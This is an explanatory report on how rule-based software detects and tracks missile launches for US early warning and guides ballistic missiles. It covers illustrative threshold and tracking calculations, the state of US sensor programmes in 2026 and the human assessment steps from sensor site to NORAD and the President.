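# Rule-based automation in US missile warning and missile guidance, and the human decisions around it

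## What rule-based automation is and where the United States uses it

The United States watches for missile attack with satellites and radars. Software detects launches in the sensor readings, joins successive readings into a path and estimates where the missile will land. Similar software steers American ballistic missiles after launch. Programmers wrote all of this behaviour in advance as formulas and conditions, and as far as public sources show, the software did not learn it from data. When a warning comes, military officers assess it, the President decides whether to use nuclear weapons, and crews carry out the order. No person steers a ballistic missile in flight, so any human judgement about where it goes comes before launch.

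The arrangement dates from the 1950s, when an air-defence system called the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment used the world's first computer network to match up radar tracks of approaching bombers and direct fighters and missiles towards them. McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations*, count it as artificial intelligence "by 1950s standards". By 1957 the Soviet Union had an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that burns for a few minutes and mostly coasts the rest of the way, and warning time shrank from hours to minutes. McDonnell and colleagues attribute the growing American reliance on computers to this shorter warning time. The US Air Force finished a set of missile-warning radars in 1961 and began launching warning satellites in the 1970s, according to Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command,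 Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*.

### Written rules and learned rules

Rule-based automation, also called rule-based AI, is software whose behaviour its programmers write. Machine learning is a set of methods that fix a program's behaviour by fitting it to data. A toy case shows the difference. Suppose a radar has followed an object for a minute and a program must label it "missile" or "not a missile". A programmer might write this, with numbers invented for the illustration:

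*If the speed is above 2 km/s, and the height is above 100 km, and the projected path meets the ground, label it a missile.*

A person can state the reason for each condition. The speed condition excludes airliners, which fly at about 0.25 km/s. The path condition excludes satellites, which move faster than 7 km/s but stay in orbit. If the rule is wrong, someone can find the faulty line and change it.

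For the learned version, engineers collect several thousand old tracks that people have already labelled. (A track is a series of detections that software attributes to one moving object.) The program computes a score for each track:

*score = w₁ × speed + w₂ × height + w₃ × lowest point of the projected path + b*

A score above zero means "missile". A training procedure, rather than a person, sets w₁, w₂, w₃ and b. It starts from arbitrary values, measures the errors on the labelled tracks, adjusts the values slightly to reduce them, and repeats. The speed at which an object starts to count as a missile might end up at 1.7 km/s only because that value separated the examples best. The four fitted values are the model's parameters. A person can still work out the rule from four parameters, but deep learning, the branch of machine learning behind most recent progress, stacks many layers of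 such sums and has far too many parameters for anyone to do that.

Whether a program is deterministic is a separate question from who sets its rule. A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input and internal state. Internal state matters because tracking software remembers earlier detections, which can change what a new detection means. The toy rule is deterministic, but a hand-written program may not be, because its author can have it draw random numbers or let the result depend on which of two processors finishes first. A trained model can also be deterministic. Once engineers freeze its parameters, the score is calculated by fixed arithmetic, and the same track gets the same label every time. Some models keep adjusting their parameters in use, as the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2024) notes in a background paper on nuclear weapons and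 AI, so an identical track could get a different label a month later.

Even when people wrote every rule in a program and the same input always gives the same output, its operators may not be able to predict what it will do in a situation they have not tested. For example, a rocket carrying a satellite spends much of its climb above 100 km and faster than 2 km/s but still below orbital speed, so its projected path meets the ground. The toy rule labels this rocket a missile because its author forgot about space launches, even though the program runs exactly as written.

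Real software fails this way too. In 2007 a software fault disabled navigation, fuel subsystems and some communications on eight F-22 fighters as they crossed the international date line. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) cite the case in *A Stable Nuclear Future* as an example of how complex automation can fail, and they consider error-free software unrealistic outside very narrow applications. Their exception is the space shuttle, whose roughly 500,000 lines of code NASA cleaned up with teams of engineers and a great deal of labour. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines. SIPRI's description of rule-based systems as predictable and transparent is therefore fair for a small, thoroughly tested program but less so for a large one.

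### Whether to call it AI

SIPRI calls both early-warning and guidance software "rule-based AI". Engineers who build such software would more likely call it signal processing (extracting information from sensor readings) and control (computing the commands that keep a machine on a path). Readers today who learn that "AI" detects missile launches will probably picture, incorrectly, a trained neural network.

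Whether rule-based automation counts as AI depends on the definition. McDonnell and colleagues define AI broadly, as a computer's ability to "perform tasks commonly associated with intelligent beings", and they include "classic AI", which they say now looks rudimentary. Horowitz and colleagues describe "first wave" AI, in which people turn their own knowledge into a structured set of if-then rules, as in airline autopilots and the automation of nuclear power plants. SIPRI's definition requires a system to infer from its input how to generate an output. An engineer could reasonably argue that a program doesn't infer anything when it applies a formula that somebody typed in.

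The evidence that the United States uses rule-based AI for missile warning is thinner than the confident wording of the sources suggests. According to SIPRI, early-warning systems use rule-based AI to detect a ballistic missile launch, work out the missile's path and pass the result to human operators. SIPRI does not name a country in that sentence, and it cites a study that McDonnell and colleagues wrote at CNA, a US research organisation, for the State Department. The study includes a table of how the United States, Russia and China use AI in nuclear operations. In the US entry for tactical warning (warning of an attack already under way), McDonnell and colleagues write that the country has "definitely" implemented classic AI to fuse data from multiple sensors and across command centres. They support that entry with a single footnote, which records an author's visit to the Cape Cod warning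 radar in January 2014.

A specialist's visit supports the claim, which is unsurprising for a system whose main parts date from the Cold War, but it was a single visit more than twelve years ago. Data fusion, which combines reports from different sensors, also differs somewhat from spotting a launch and computing a trajectory. McDonnell and colleagues say it is unclear whether the United States has gone beyond classic AI for tactical warning.

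For guidance, SIPRI cites Horowitz and colleagues and a 2022 book chapter by J. Baldus. Horowitz and colleagues write that once an ICBM or a submarine-launched ballistic missile is in the air, it relies on "automation" to hold its trajectory and navigate by inertial or astro-inertial inputs. Inertial guidance steers by the missile's own measurements of its acceleration and rotation, without outside signals, and astro-inertial guidance adds sightings of stars. The sentence does not use the term "AI", but earlier in the paper they explain that by automated systems they generally mean first-wave, rule-based ones, so SIPRI's reading is legitimate. The if-then description fits guidance rather loosely, because a guidance computer mostly solves equations of motion and is rule-based in the sense that people wrote those equations.

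Mishra and Reiner (2025) confuse the terms in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, a later primer from the Institute for Security and Technology in the United States. They repeat SIPRI's sentence about rule-based early warning almost word for word, but place it under the heading "Traditional Machine Learning", which they define as algorithms that learn from data. They also describe expert systems as programs that improve with experience, whereas Horowitz and colleagues use "expert" for hand-written rules that do not change by themselves. The primer's footnote for the warning sentence cites SIPRI, so the heading adds no evidence that the warning systems learn anything. SIPRI's distinction is more useful because it depends on whether a person or a training procedure set the software's behaviour.

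### The chain from sensor to missile

Both kinds of software are part of, or connected to, nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the sensors, networks, procedures and people that warn the President and carry presidential orders to the nuclear forces. The Pentagon gives NC3 five functions: monitoring the situation, planning, decision-making, directing the forces and managing them. Cortino and Murphy count more than 250 components and describe the whole as a patchwork that grew over decades. NC3 has to meet two conflicting demands, which are to ensure that a launch the President orders is always possible and to prevent any launch that is accidental or lacks presidential authority.

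In an attack, infrared satellites would detect the heat of a missile's exhaust while its engines burn, and ground radars would pick the missile up later as it coasts. The resulting tracks go to warning centres, where NORAD, the US-Canadian command responsible for warning of attack on North America, assesses whether an attack is happening. The National Military Command Center in the Pentagon supports the President and senior defence leaders, and US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which operates the nuclear forces and plans their use, supplies the options. If the President orders a launch, the order travels as an emergency action message to crews in missile fields, submarines and bombers. Bomber crews can still turn back after takeoff, but the Minuteman III missiles in silos and the Trident II missiles in submarines fly without a crew.

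The sequence must finish within a missile's flight time. An ICBM takes about 30 minutes to fly from Russia to the United States, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Rethinking Land-Based Nuclear Missiles* (2020). In the disarmament group Global Zero's timeline of a Russian attack (2020), an American satellite detects the missile's exhaust about one minute after launch, during a powered phase of four to seven minutes.

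Missiles launched from submarines can arrive much sooner, because a submarine can get close to its target. Ignoring air resistance, an object on the path that takes the least energy needs about 32 minutes to cover 10,000 km and about 12 minutes to cover 2,000 km. A flatter path would be quicker but would need more fuel to cover the same distance.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) estimates that the American launch process takes two minutes for ICBMs and twelve for submarine missiles. If an incoming missile's flight lasts 30 minutes, that leaves at most 28 or 18 minutes for crews to identify and report the attack, commanders to explain the President's options and their consequences, and the President to decide. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) cites analysts' estimate that the President would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options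 and decide. For a missile fired from 2,000 km away, all of these steps would have to fit into about ten minutes if the silos are to launch before it lands. This shortage of time creates the pressure to automate the early steps.

### Where people act

Three phrases describe a person's role in an automated action. With a human *in the loop*, the action cannot proceed without a person's decision. With a human *on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person supervises and can step in. With people *out of the loop*, the system acts without supervision, at least for a time; Horowitz and colleagues call this full autonomy. The phrases apply to particular actions. A person can be in the loop for one step of the chain and out of it for the next, so describing a whole weapon system with one phrase means little.

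At the sensor, software turns readings into tracks without anyone approving each detection. The first human judgement comes at the warning centre, where operators receive the launch and trajectory information "for validation", in SIPRI's words. The President's decision is entirely human, and American policy is to keep it so. People also send the order and crews execute it, although software carries the message between them. No one controls the missiles in flight, and this has been true since ICBMs entered service. The National Security Archive, a research library of declassified US documents, writes of the early ICBMs that "once launched, they could not be recalled".

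Cortino and Murphy recount that the American response in a 2024 United Nations report on autonomous weapons objected to the phrase "human in the loop". It said the phrase obscures what autonomy means, since many weapons in common use already run with little human interaction. For example, people control a ballistic missile by choosing its target and ordering its launch, but it needs no further human decisions during its flight.

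### What secrecy hides

No public source states how much of this is classified, and outsiders cannot work it out. The sensors, their general locations, the command posts and the order of events are public, but the source code, the thresholds for declaring a launch and the detailed performance of the warning software are not. SIPRI says information about plans for further use of AI in nuclear forces is "severely limited" because of the secrecy around weapon programmes.

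McDonnell and colleagues worked from open sources in three languages and attached a likelihood to most of their entries. The highest term on their scale is "almost certainly", meaning 95 to 99 per cent, but in their entry on American warning they use "definitely", which is stronger than any term on the scale. They also judge the United States far more open about military AI than Russia or China, which makes the American case easier to assess.

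Machine-learning software may already be used alongside the older programs. Mishra and Reiner describe a NORAD tool named Pathfinder as a machine-learning application. It fuses data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture for operators. Pathfinder does a different job from the code that first declares a launch, and public documents do not show how much it now influences that code. Nobody outside the government has inspected the programs, so the claim that American missile warning is rule-based rests on specialists' descriptions and the age of the systems.

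## How satellites and radars detect a launch

The warning code is secret, but the physics behind it is in textbooks, and official documents describe the main steps. *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026), an audit for Congress by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), explains how the newest satellites turn pictures into tracks. A 2011 STRATCOM instruction sets out how the military runs missile warning. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, quotes much of it from a partly blacked-out copy that STRATCOM released. He cautions that a newer instruction may have replaced the 2011 one.

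### From hot exhaust to a detection

An ICBM's exhaust contains very hot water vapour and carbon dioxide, which give off strong infrared light at certain wavelengths. The same gases in the cool lower atmosphere absorb much of the light from the ground at those wavelengths, so the Earth looks fairly dark to a satellite sensor tuned to them. The sensor may not detect the missile, however, until it has climbed through the thickest air and any cloud. That fits Global Zero's estimate that detection comes about a minute after launch.

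The main American warning satellites orbit about 22,300 miles (35,900 km) up. At that height, a satellite circles at the rate the Earth turns, so it stays above one point on the equator and keeps the same part of the planet in view. Its sensor contains a grid of infrared detectors that convert incoming light into electrical signals, which form a picture. If the grid were 1,000 detectors by 1,000 and covered the whole visible face of the Earth, each detector would cover a patch about 13 km across. Early in the flight, a missile's exhaust plume is far smaller than that, so the detector's reading combines light from the plume with light from everything else in the patch.

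The software has to remove this background before it can find the missile. The simplest way is to keep a running average of each cell's recent readings and subtract it from the new one. Suppose a cell has averaged 200 units over the past few minutes and now reads 260, an excess of 60. If the cell's readings normally scatter around their average by about 10 units (their standard deviation), the excess is 6 standard deviations.

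The software then compares that excess with a threshold that people chose in advance. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) write in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* that the American system automatically generates an alert when processed data exceed preset limits, for example on heat or the shape of the path, though they inferred parts of their account. The STRATCOM instruction supports the general picture. It defines detection as picking out an event such as a missile launch from a background that includes the aurora, solar glare, interference and known satellites.

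### Choosing the threshold

A low threshold catches faint missiles but produces many false detections. Their number is easy to underestimate because a sensor makes so many tests. The numbers in the following example are invented.

A sensor has one million picture cells, and the software tests each of them every 10 seconds. That makes 8,640 rounds a day, or 8.64 billion tests. No missile is flying, and what remains after subtraction is random noise that follows the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution. Such noise rises more than 5 standard deviations above its average with a probability of about 2.87 × 10⁻⁷, or roughly once in 3.5 million tests. So the expected number of false crossings is:

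*8.64 × 10⁹ × 2.87 × 10⁻⁷ ≈ 2,500 a day*

Raising the threshold to 6 standard deviations cuts this to about 8.5 a day. But suppose a missile's exhaust has an average strength of 6 standard deviations. Noise pushes each reading above or below that average, so the missile crosses the lower threshold 84% of the time and the higher one only half the time.

A better rule exploits the fact that a burning engine stays lit. The software can keep the threshold at 5 but require three successive crossings. If the noise in each round is independent of the noise in the others, the three probabilities multiply:

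*8.64 × 10⁹ × (2.87 × 10⁻⁷)³ ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ a day*

That is one false alarm in about 13 million years. Requiring three crossings in a row adds a 20-second wait for the second and third readings. It also makes faint missiles easier to miss, since they produce three crossings in a row only about 60% of the time (0.84³).

| Rule (invented sensor) | False alarms from random noise | Chance of catching a source of average strength 6 at the first attempt | Extra wait |
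|---|---|---|---|
| One crossing of 5 | about 2,500 a day | 84% | none |
| One crossing of 6 | about 8.5 a day | 50% | none |
| Two successive crossings of 5 | about one in 4 years | 71% | 10 seconds |
| Three successive crossings of 5 | about one in 13 million years | 60% | 20 seconds |

The 60% chance covers only the first three readings, and an engine that burns for four minutes gives the software 24. By the sixth reading, the chance of three crossings in a row has risen to 88%. On average, the three-crossing rule needs 4.3 readings to catch this missile and the single-crossing rule needs 1.2, so the stricter rule delays the warning by about half a minute. A compromise is to require any two crossings out of three, which catches the missile within the first three readings 93% of the time and gives a false alarm from random noise about once in two years.

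Which of these rules is best depends on how much harm a missed or late warning would do compared with a false one. The STRATCOM instruction likewise describes the relation between performance and the rate of anomalous reports as adjustable, and adds that the potential for such reports "can never be eliminated". For short-range missiles aimed at troops in the field, commanders have adopted what the instruction calls "assured" warning. They want the report as fast as possible and accept more false ones, since a soldier who takes cover unnecessarily loses only a few minutes. For an attack on North America, the instruction requires warning that is unambiguous as well as timely. Hayes points out that the same satellites and ground stations serve both purposes, so the difference lies largely in the rules for releasing a report.

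### Why real backgrounds are harder

The figure of 13 million years comes from cubing the probability, which is valid only if the rounds are independent, meaning that a high reading in one doesn't make a high reading in the next more likely. This is roughly true of electronic noise inside a detector, but not of readings caused by the Earth.

Waiting for further crossings removes random noise very efficiently but does almost nothing about a persistent bright object, such as the sunlit edge of a high cloud, which will still be bright in 10 seconds. If, at any moment, just one of the million cells contains an edge bright enough to cross the threshold, and each such edge lasts a minute before another appears elsewhere, the sensor produces 1,440 false detections a day. All of them pass the three-crossing test.

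Background subtraction can itself create false signals. If the satellite's aim drifts by a fraction of a cell, the edge of the cloud moves into a neighbouring cell whose running average is still that of dark ocean. The software subtracts the dark average from the bright reading and gets a large excess. A bank of cloud can cause this in many cells at once.

The calculation is also very sensitive to the noise estimate. If the true standard deviation is 20% larger than the software's figure, a threshold set at 5 standard deviations is really at about 4.2, and the number of false crossings rises from 2,500 a day to about 130,000. Engineers can limit this error by measuring the scatter in each region of the picture and setting a separate threshold for each, though this somewhat reduces sensitivity over the busiest regions. A false-alarm rate calculated from the Gaussian formula alone describes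 only the detector, which is the easy part of the problem.

### Linking detections into a track

A missile can move to a different cell between readings, so the software has to match new detections with old ones. According to GAO, the processor on board the newest satellites marks possible missiles in the raw images, then joins these detections into tracks that record position, movement across the image and brightness.

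The standard method is to predict where the object should be and then correct the prediction with the new measurement. Suppose the software predicts that a missile is now 100 km along its path, with an uncertainty (standard deviation) of 4 km. A new measurement puts it at 106 km, with an uncertainty of 2 km. These numbers are invented too. The corrected estimate is:

*new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)*

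The weight K comes from the squares of the two uncertainties:

*K = 4² ÷ (4² + 2²) = 16 ÷ 20 = 0.8*

So the new estimate is 100 + 0.8 × 6 = 104.8 km. It is closer to the measurement than to the prediction because the measurement was more precise. The combined uncertainty falls to about 1.8 km, lower than that of either figure alone. The software corrects the missile's speed in the same way, uses the new speed to predict the next position, widens the uncertainty to allow for whatever may happen in between, and repeats the cycle. Engineers call this a Kalman filter. The stored position, speed and uncertainty are the tracker's internal state.

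The prediction also helps the software match detections with tracks. In the example, the difference between prediction and measurement should have a standard deviation of about 4.5 km (the square root of 20). A programmer might set the software to accept any detection within three times that distance, about 13 km, and to start a new track for anything farther away.

If the limit is too tight, one missile can end up with two tracks. An operating unit may then report the missile under two track numbers, which the STRATCOM instruction calls a "double release". The unit must cancel one of them at once. If the limit is too loose, two missiles close together can merge into one track.

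Communications can also create duplicates. The 2011 system sent the same report by a fast route and by a slower one built to survive an attack, to make delivery more likely. Software at the receiving centre had to recognise and delete the later copy, because otherwise one missile would have looked like two.

A single satellite measures a missile's direction but not its distance, so the track it produces is two-dimensional, a line across a picture. To calculate the missile's path through space, the software needs a second satellite observing the missile from another angle, and it then finds where the two lines of sight meet. GAO notes that the new low-orbit system will do this on the ground, fusing two-dimensional tracks from several satellites into three-dimensional ones. For battlefield warning, STRATCOM's 2011 instruction gave a region the top readiness rating only if two satellites covered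 all of it.

### Identifying the missile and predicting where it lands

Different missiles burn for different lengths of time, and a missile with several stages dims briefly as one stage drops away and the next ignites. The software can compare the missile's brightness record and path with stored profiles of known types. One simple method adds up the squared differences between the new record and each profile, then picks the profile with the smallest total. If only one satellite has the missile in view, the software can't measure the missile's distance, but it can estimate it by assuming that the missile climbs like others of its presumed type.

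Under the STRATCOM instruction, a report whose final version gives the wrong type counts as a formal error, because the type triggers particular actions at higher levels. The instruction also has categories for planned American and Canadian launches, sorted by whether sensors are likely to detect them and whether they could turn into a reportable event. A rule that uses such advance notice avoids the toy rule's mistake with satellite launches, but it doesn't help with unannounced rockets.

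The software estimates the launch point by extending the track backwards to the ground, and it takes the heading from the track's direction over the surface. These two estimates are available early and are often enough to show which countries could be at risk.

Predicting the impact point takes longer, because it depends on the missile's speed when the engines stop. For a 10,000 km flight on the path that needs the least energy, that speed is about 7.2 km/s. Near this value, each additional metre per second carries the missile about 6 km farther, ignoring air resistance and the Earth's rotation. An error of 10 m/s, about one part in 700, therefore moves the predicted impact point by about 60 km.

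Even precise measurements can't pinpoint where a missile will land while its engines are still burning. A missile accelerating at 50 m/s² gains 50 m/s in one second, so one more second of thrust adds about 300 km to its range. Until burnout, the software can reliably predict only a large impact area, which it narrows as the flight goes on. The 2011 instruction allowed for this in battlefield warnings, which had to include an estimated time of impact and either an impact point or the areas at risk, with refinements to follow.

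### What the radars add

Once the engines stop, the bright exhaust disappears and ground radars take over. A radar sends out a radio pulse and times the echo, which takes 20 milliseconds to return from an object 3,000 km away. The timing gives the object's distance and the beam gives its direction, so one radar can locate it in three dimensions, while doing so with infrared satellites requires at least two. The large American warning radars have a flat face covered with small antennas. They steer their beams electronically by adjusting the timing of the signals across the face, so they can switch between objects almost instantly.

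Ground radars cannot detect a missile below the horizon, because radio waves at the frequencies they use travel in nearly straight lines and the Earth blocks them. A missile on the 10,000 km path reaches a height of about 1,300 km at the midpoint, and even then a ground radar can detect it only from within about 3,800 km, measured along the surface. A radar beside the target could not detect the missile until after the halfway point, some 16 minutes into the flight. This is why the United States puts warning radars in places such as Greenland and Alaska, close to the paths that missiles would take across the Arctic.

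A missile's path is easier to predict once its engines stop, because above the atmosphere gravity is almost the only force on it. Three numbers for its position and three for its velocity determine the rest of its path until it re-enters the atmosphere. The radar uses each echo to correct these six numbers through the same cycle of prediction and measurement. If the satellites' estimate of the missile's speed is off by 10 m/s and the radar cuts that error to 1 m/s, the resulting error in the predicted impact point drops from about 60 km to about 6 km.

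Radars also pick up objects that aren't missiles, mainly satellites and debris. The natural way to rule these out is to check whether an object's path meets the ground, as in the toy rule, and to compare the object against a catalogue of known ones. The warning radars help maintain that catalogue, since the 2011 instruction lists space surveillance among their duties. An infrared satellite and a radar rely on different physics, so a report from both, which the military calls dual phenomenology, is much harder to attribute to a quirk of one sensor.

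Hayes lists the radars as they stood in 2011. Three Upgraded Early Warning Radars, at Thule in Greenland, Beale in California and Fylingdales in Britain, both warned of attack and supplied tracks to missile defences. Two older Early Warning Radars stood at Clear in Alaska and on Cape Cod. A further radar, with the cumbersome name of Perimeter Acquisition Radar Attack Characterization System, had the task of describing an attack as well as detecting it. The list is fifteen years old and no guide to which equipment each site has now. (Thule, for a start, is now called Pituffik.)

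The same instruction rated how much of the threat area each type of sensor covered. The best rating, "green", meant 75 per cent or more, so a type of sensor could earn it with up to a quarter of the area uncovered.

### Inputs that fixed rules handle badly

The calculations above were designed for a hot rocket on a ballistic path against a quiet background. They work well in that case, and less well the more the input differs from it.

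Sunlight reflected off clouds is the oldest difficulty, and it led to a well-known Soviet false alarm in 1983. Its brightness depends on the height and shape of the cloud and on the angles between the sun, the cloud and the satellite, which change with the hour and the season. A programmer can write a rule for the angles at which glare is likely, but it will still be wrong for some clouds. The problem is worse from low orbit because the satellite moves quickly over the ground, so the whole background shifts between images. A running average for each cell is then nearly useless unless the software first aligns successive images. GAO lists this among the main difficulties of warning from low orbit.

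An unfamiliar missile causes a different kind of error. The sensor may detect its hot exhaust clearly, but nothing in the library of profiles fits. A crude rule will return the nearest match anyway. If the presumed type burns for three minutes and the real missile burns for four, the early estimates of range will be far too short, although later measurements should expose the mistake. A more careful rule returns "unknown" when even the best match is poor, which gives operators less information but avoids misleading them.

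Predictions are less reliable for vehicles that can manoeuvre. Hypersonic weapons travel at more than five times the speed of sound, spend most of their flight inside the atmosphere and can turn. If one accelerates sideways at 10 m/s², about the acceleration due to gravity, for a minute, it ends up 18 km from where a straight-line prediction would put it and is moving sideways at 600 m/s. The programmer can assume a larger uncertainty in the prediction, which raises the weight K and lets the track follow the turn. But the track then also follows the noise in the measurements, so it becomes less accurate when the vehicle flies straight. Software can also run several models of motion side by side and rely most on whichever currently fits best. While the vehicle can still turn, its path isn't settled, so neither method can predict a single impact point, only an area where it might land.

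Such vehicles are also harder to detect after their rockets burn out, because the heat of friction with the air is fainter than a rocket's exhaust. They also fly low, so a ground radar must be closer to detect them. It can detect an object 50 km up only from within about 800 km, compared with 3,800 km for the ICBM at its highest point. According to GAO, the Pentagon has concluded that its existing systems may be unable to warn effectively of such threats. Machine learning is one proposed remedy, but the Pentagon is spending most visibly on more satellites in lower orbits.

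### The sensors in service in late 2026

The United States is replacing its missile warning satellites, and several parts of the replacement are behind schedule. Albon (2026), in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*, reported on 1 October that the Space Force had retired the last two satellites of the oldest generation, the Defense Support Program, which launched its first satellite in 1970 and eventually numbered 23. Both satellites took part in a final exercise in early September before controllers moved them to a graveyard orbit.

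The Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS) now does most of the launch detection. According to The Cipher Brief, a national-security news site, it has six dedicated satellites, the first launched in 2011, and sensors on four other satellites. Some sensors follow highly elliptical orbits that keep them for long periods over the far north, which satellites above the equator cover poorly. When STRATCOM wrote its 2011 instruction, the ground station at Buckley in Colorado combined the data into event reports, and other sites were ready to take over.

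The planned successor is Next-Generation Overhead Persistent Infrared, or Next-Gen OPIR, with two satellites above the equator and two in polar orbits. GAO expects the new sensors to be more sensitive but describes the design as similar to the existing one. Breaking Defense (2025), a defence news site, quoted GAO as saying that the first equatorial satellite would launch no earlier than March 2026 because the 2025 launch schedule was full. RTX (2026), which makes the sensors, announced in April 2026 that the first satellite was complete and that it had delivered the sensor for the second. As late as 1 October, Albon described the Space Force as still preparing to start fielding its new architecture.

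The polar satellites have an additional problem, which is money. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), published in July, gives launch dates of September 2028 and September 2030, with a first usable capability in 2030 and the full one in 2032. The programme reported that it was on time. Yet the Space Force asked for no money for it in the 2027 budget, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Space Force FY27 Budget Request for Key Orbital Capabilities*, on the ground that satellites in low and medium orbits will cover the pole. The House Armed Services Committee's draft of the defence bill put back $415 million. GAO's schedule therefore assumes funding that the service itself no longer wants to provide. (Saltini and colleagues write about the polar satellites as if they were already on watch. They aren't.)

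New satellites also need new software on the ground. The ground part of Next-Gen OPIR is FORGE (Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution), which Air & Space Forces Magazine describes as the segment for commanding the satellites and processing their data. FORGE is the part of the programme closest to the calculations in this section, and the hardest to follow from outside. GAO's 2021 audit *Missile Warning Satellites*, which has the same title as the 2026 audit, already listed an interim version of FORGE for early operations. Five years later, ExecutiveBiz's *BAE Systems Completes Payload Component Delivery for Space Force NGP Program* still described FORGE by what it "is intended to" modernise. That article is a trade-press summary rather than an audit, so it doesn't show how much of the warning data FORGE already handles.

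The largest change is the move to low orbit. The Space Development Agency, part of the Space Force, plans a network of at least 300 to 500 satellites that track missiles and relay data by laser. A satellite in low orbit is closer to a faint target, and losing one matters less when there are hundreds. But each satellite can observe a given region for only about 10 minutes. GAO cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate that four satellites in the high orbit provide coverage comparable to 72 in low orbit. The software therefore has to transfer tracking of a missile from one satellite to the next, possibly many times, without losing the track or starting a duplicate. The agency also plans to move more of the processing onto the satellites, which will form tracks on board and send them to the ground.

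This network can't yet replace any existing system. Smith (2026) reports in *SDA's Third Tranche 1 Launch Puts 21 More Data Transport Satellites* that the first group meant for operational use will have 154 satellites, of which 28 carry tracking sensors and the rest relay data. The agency had 63 satellites in orbit in July and expects the group to begin delivering capability in 2027. Wall (2026) reports in *SpaceX launches 21 satellites to orbit for the US military* that another 21, all for data transport, launched on 10 October. Full capability depends on a later group that the agency plans to start launching in 2029, and every satellite needs replacing after about five years.

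The Pentagon plans to spend nearly $35 billion on the network through fiscal year 2029, but GAO found no reliable estimate of its lifetime cost and no schedule for the network as a whole. GAO also judged that the agency had overrated the readiness of some critical technology, including the spacecraft. Military commands told the auditors that they had too little information about whether or when the promised capabilities would arrive.

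## How people assess a machine's warning

Before a warning leaves a sensor site, software reduces it to a short message giving the missile's probable type, launch point and heading, and the areas at risk. People must then judge whether North America is under attack. The President could hear their judgment within ten minutes of the launch, quite possibly before any radar has detected the missile.

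Public accounts of the procedure come from different decades and are easy to confuse. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), describes how it worked in the Cold War. STRATCOM's instruction 534-16 dates from 2011. Space Operations Command's *Space Warning Squadrons* (2022), a Space Force directive, covers the units that run the sensors. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair 2019), published by Global Zero, gives a minute-by-minute sequence. Blair had been a missile launch officer and studied nuclear command for decades, but the sequence is his own estimate, not an official schedule.

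His timings for a Russian ICBM attack run as follows.

| Minutes after launch | What the software supplies | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A satellite detection, which reaches NORAD, STRATCOM and the Pentagon together | Warning teams start to assess it |
| By 4 | An early track and a broad area at risk | Teams report no, medium or high confidence in a threat to North America |
| 4 to 9 | Updated tracks | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the President and call advisers |
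| 9 to 10 | Estimates of what each response would do | The STRATCOM commander briefs the President |
| 10 to 15 | Radar tracks and narrower impact areas | Teams confirm the attack, or fail to |
| 10 to 17 | Further updates | The President consults and decides |

### The sensor site

The operators who run the sensor see the report first. They can say whether the equipment is behaving normally, which is information the software may not have. In 1980, moving or reconfiguring a sensor was a routine reason for officers to confer, because it could make the system produce odd data.

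STRATCOM's 2011 instruction left open whether a machine or a person sends the first report. If noise looked like a missile, "the sensor system and or operator" could notify the command centres. The rules for battlefield warning were more specific. In peacetime, an operator had to take two separate actions to release a missile report, such as pressing the release button twice. Hayes notes that this is not the two-person rule. The same person takes both actions, so the procedure guards against an accidental press but does little to prevent a report that the operator wrongly believes is true. In a crisis or war, the site commander could drop the requirement for a second action.

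The same battlefield rules named the errors an operator could make. A report of something that did not happen, or did not meet the criteria for release, was a "false report", which the unit had to cancel at once. Failing to release a report that did meet the criteria was a "mission failure". An operator could tell from those labels that STRATCOM thought failing to release a valid report was the worse mistake. That fits "assured" warning, which tolerates more false reports.

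Units also had to report any outage likely to last more than two minutes, with its cause and expected end. People further up the chain need to know about outages because a lack of radar detections is evidence that no attack is under way only if the radar is working.

The performance standards for operators are mostly secret. STRATCOM scored battlefield warning on ten measures but redacted all ten from the document it released. Hayes guesses that they include the delay between detection and report and the time left before impact. For warning of an attack on North America, the public standard requires only that the warning be timely, accurate, continuous and unambiguous.

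Operators get plenty of practice with real missiles, though these are heading somewhere other than the United States. Hayes cites a figure of six to 20 missiles on an uneventful shift at the Buckley ground station, and in recent wars the number has reached hundreds in a day.

### The assessment at NORAD

Under the 2011 instruction, the NORAD commander validated and assessed any event that could threaten North America and warned the American and Canadian governments. Regional commanders reported attacks on American forces and allies in their own areas. STRATCOM assessed attacks on American satellites, and it took over the other assessments if the responsible command could not make them. Some of this work has since moved to US Space Command, which the Pentagon re-established in 2019. Under the 2022 directive, the warning squadrons send their data to NORAD's command centre and to US Space Command's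 missile warning centres.

By this stage software has combined the reports from different sensors, and people at NORAD add information from elsewhere. *Defensive Watch*, a 1985 article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes the command director contacting sensor sites around the world as soon as a report arrives. In the command post at Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, one group of specialists checked whether the object was among the roughly 4,000 then known to be in space, another reported on solar activity, and an intelligence team looked for anything that might explain the launch.

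The catalogue check is simple matching, which a computer does faster than a person. The call to the sensor site is harder to automate, because whoever answers can look at the original readings and may know about a fault that nobody has entered into a computer.

In Blair's timeline, the teams have three minutes after the satellite's first detection to give their first statement of confidence. The missiles' engines may still be burning then, so the predicted impact area is still very large and the teams have to rely on the launch point, heading and number of missiles.

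In March 1980, Soviet submarines launched four missiles from near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, as part of troop training. The sensors were working, but the predicted impact area for one missile initially covered Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Officers convened a threat assessment and ended it five minutes later, when better tracking put the impacts in Kamchatka, on the Soviet Pacific coast.

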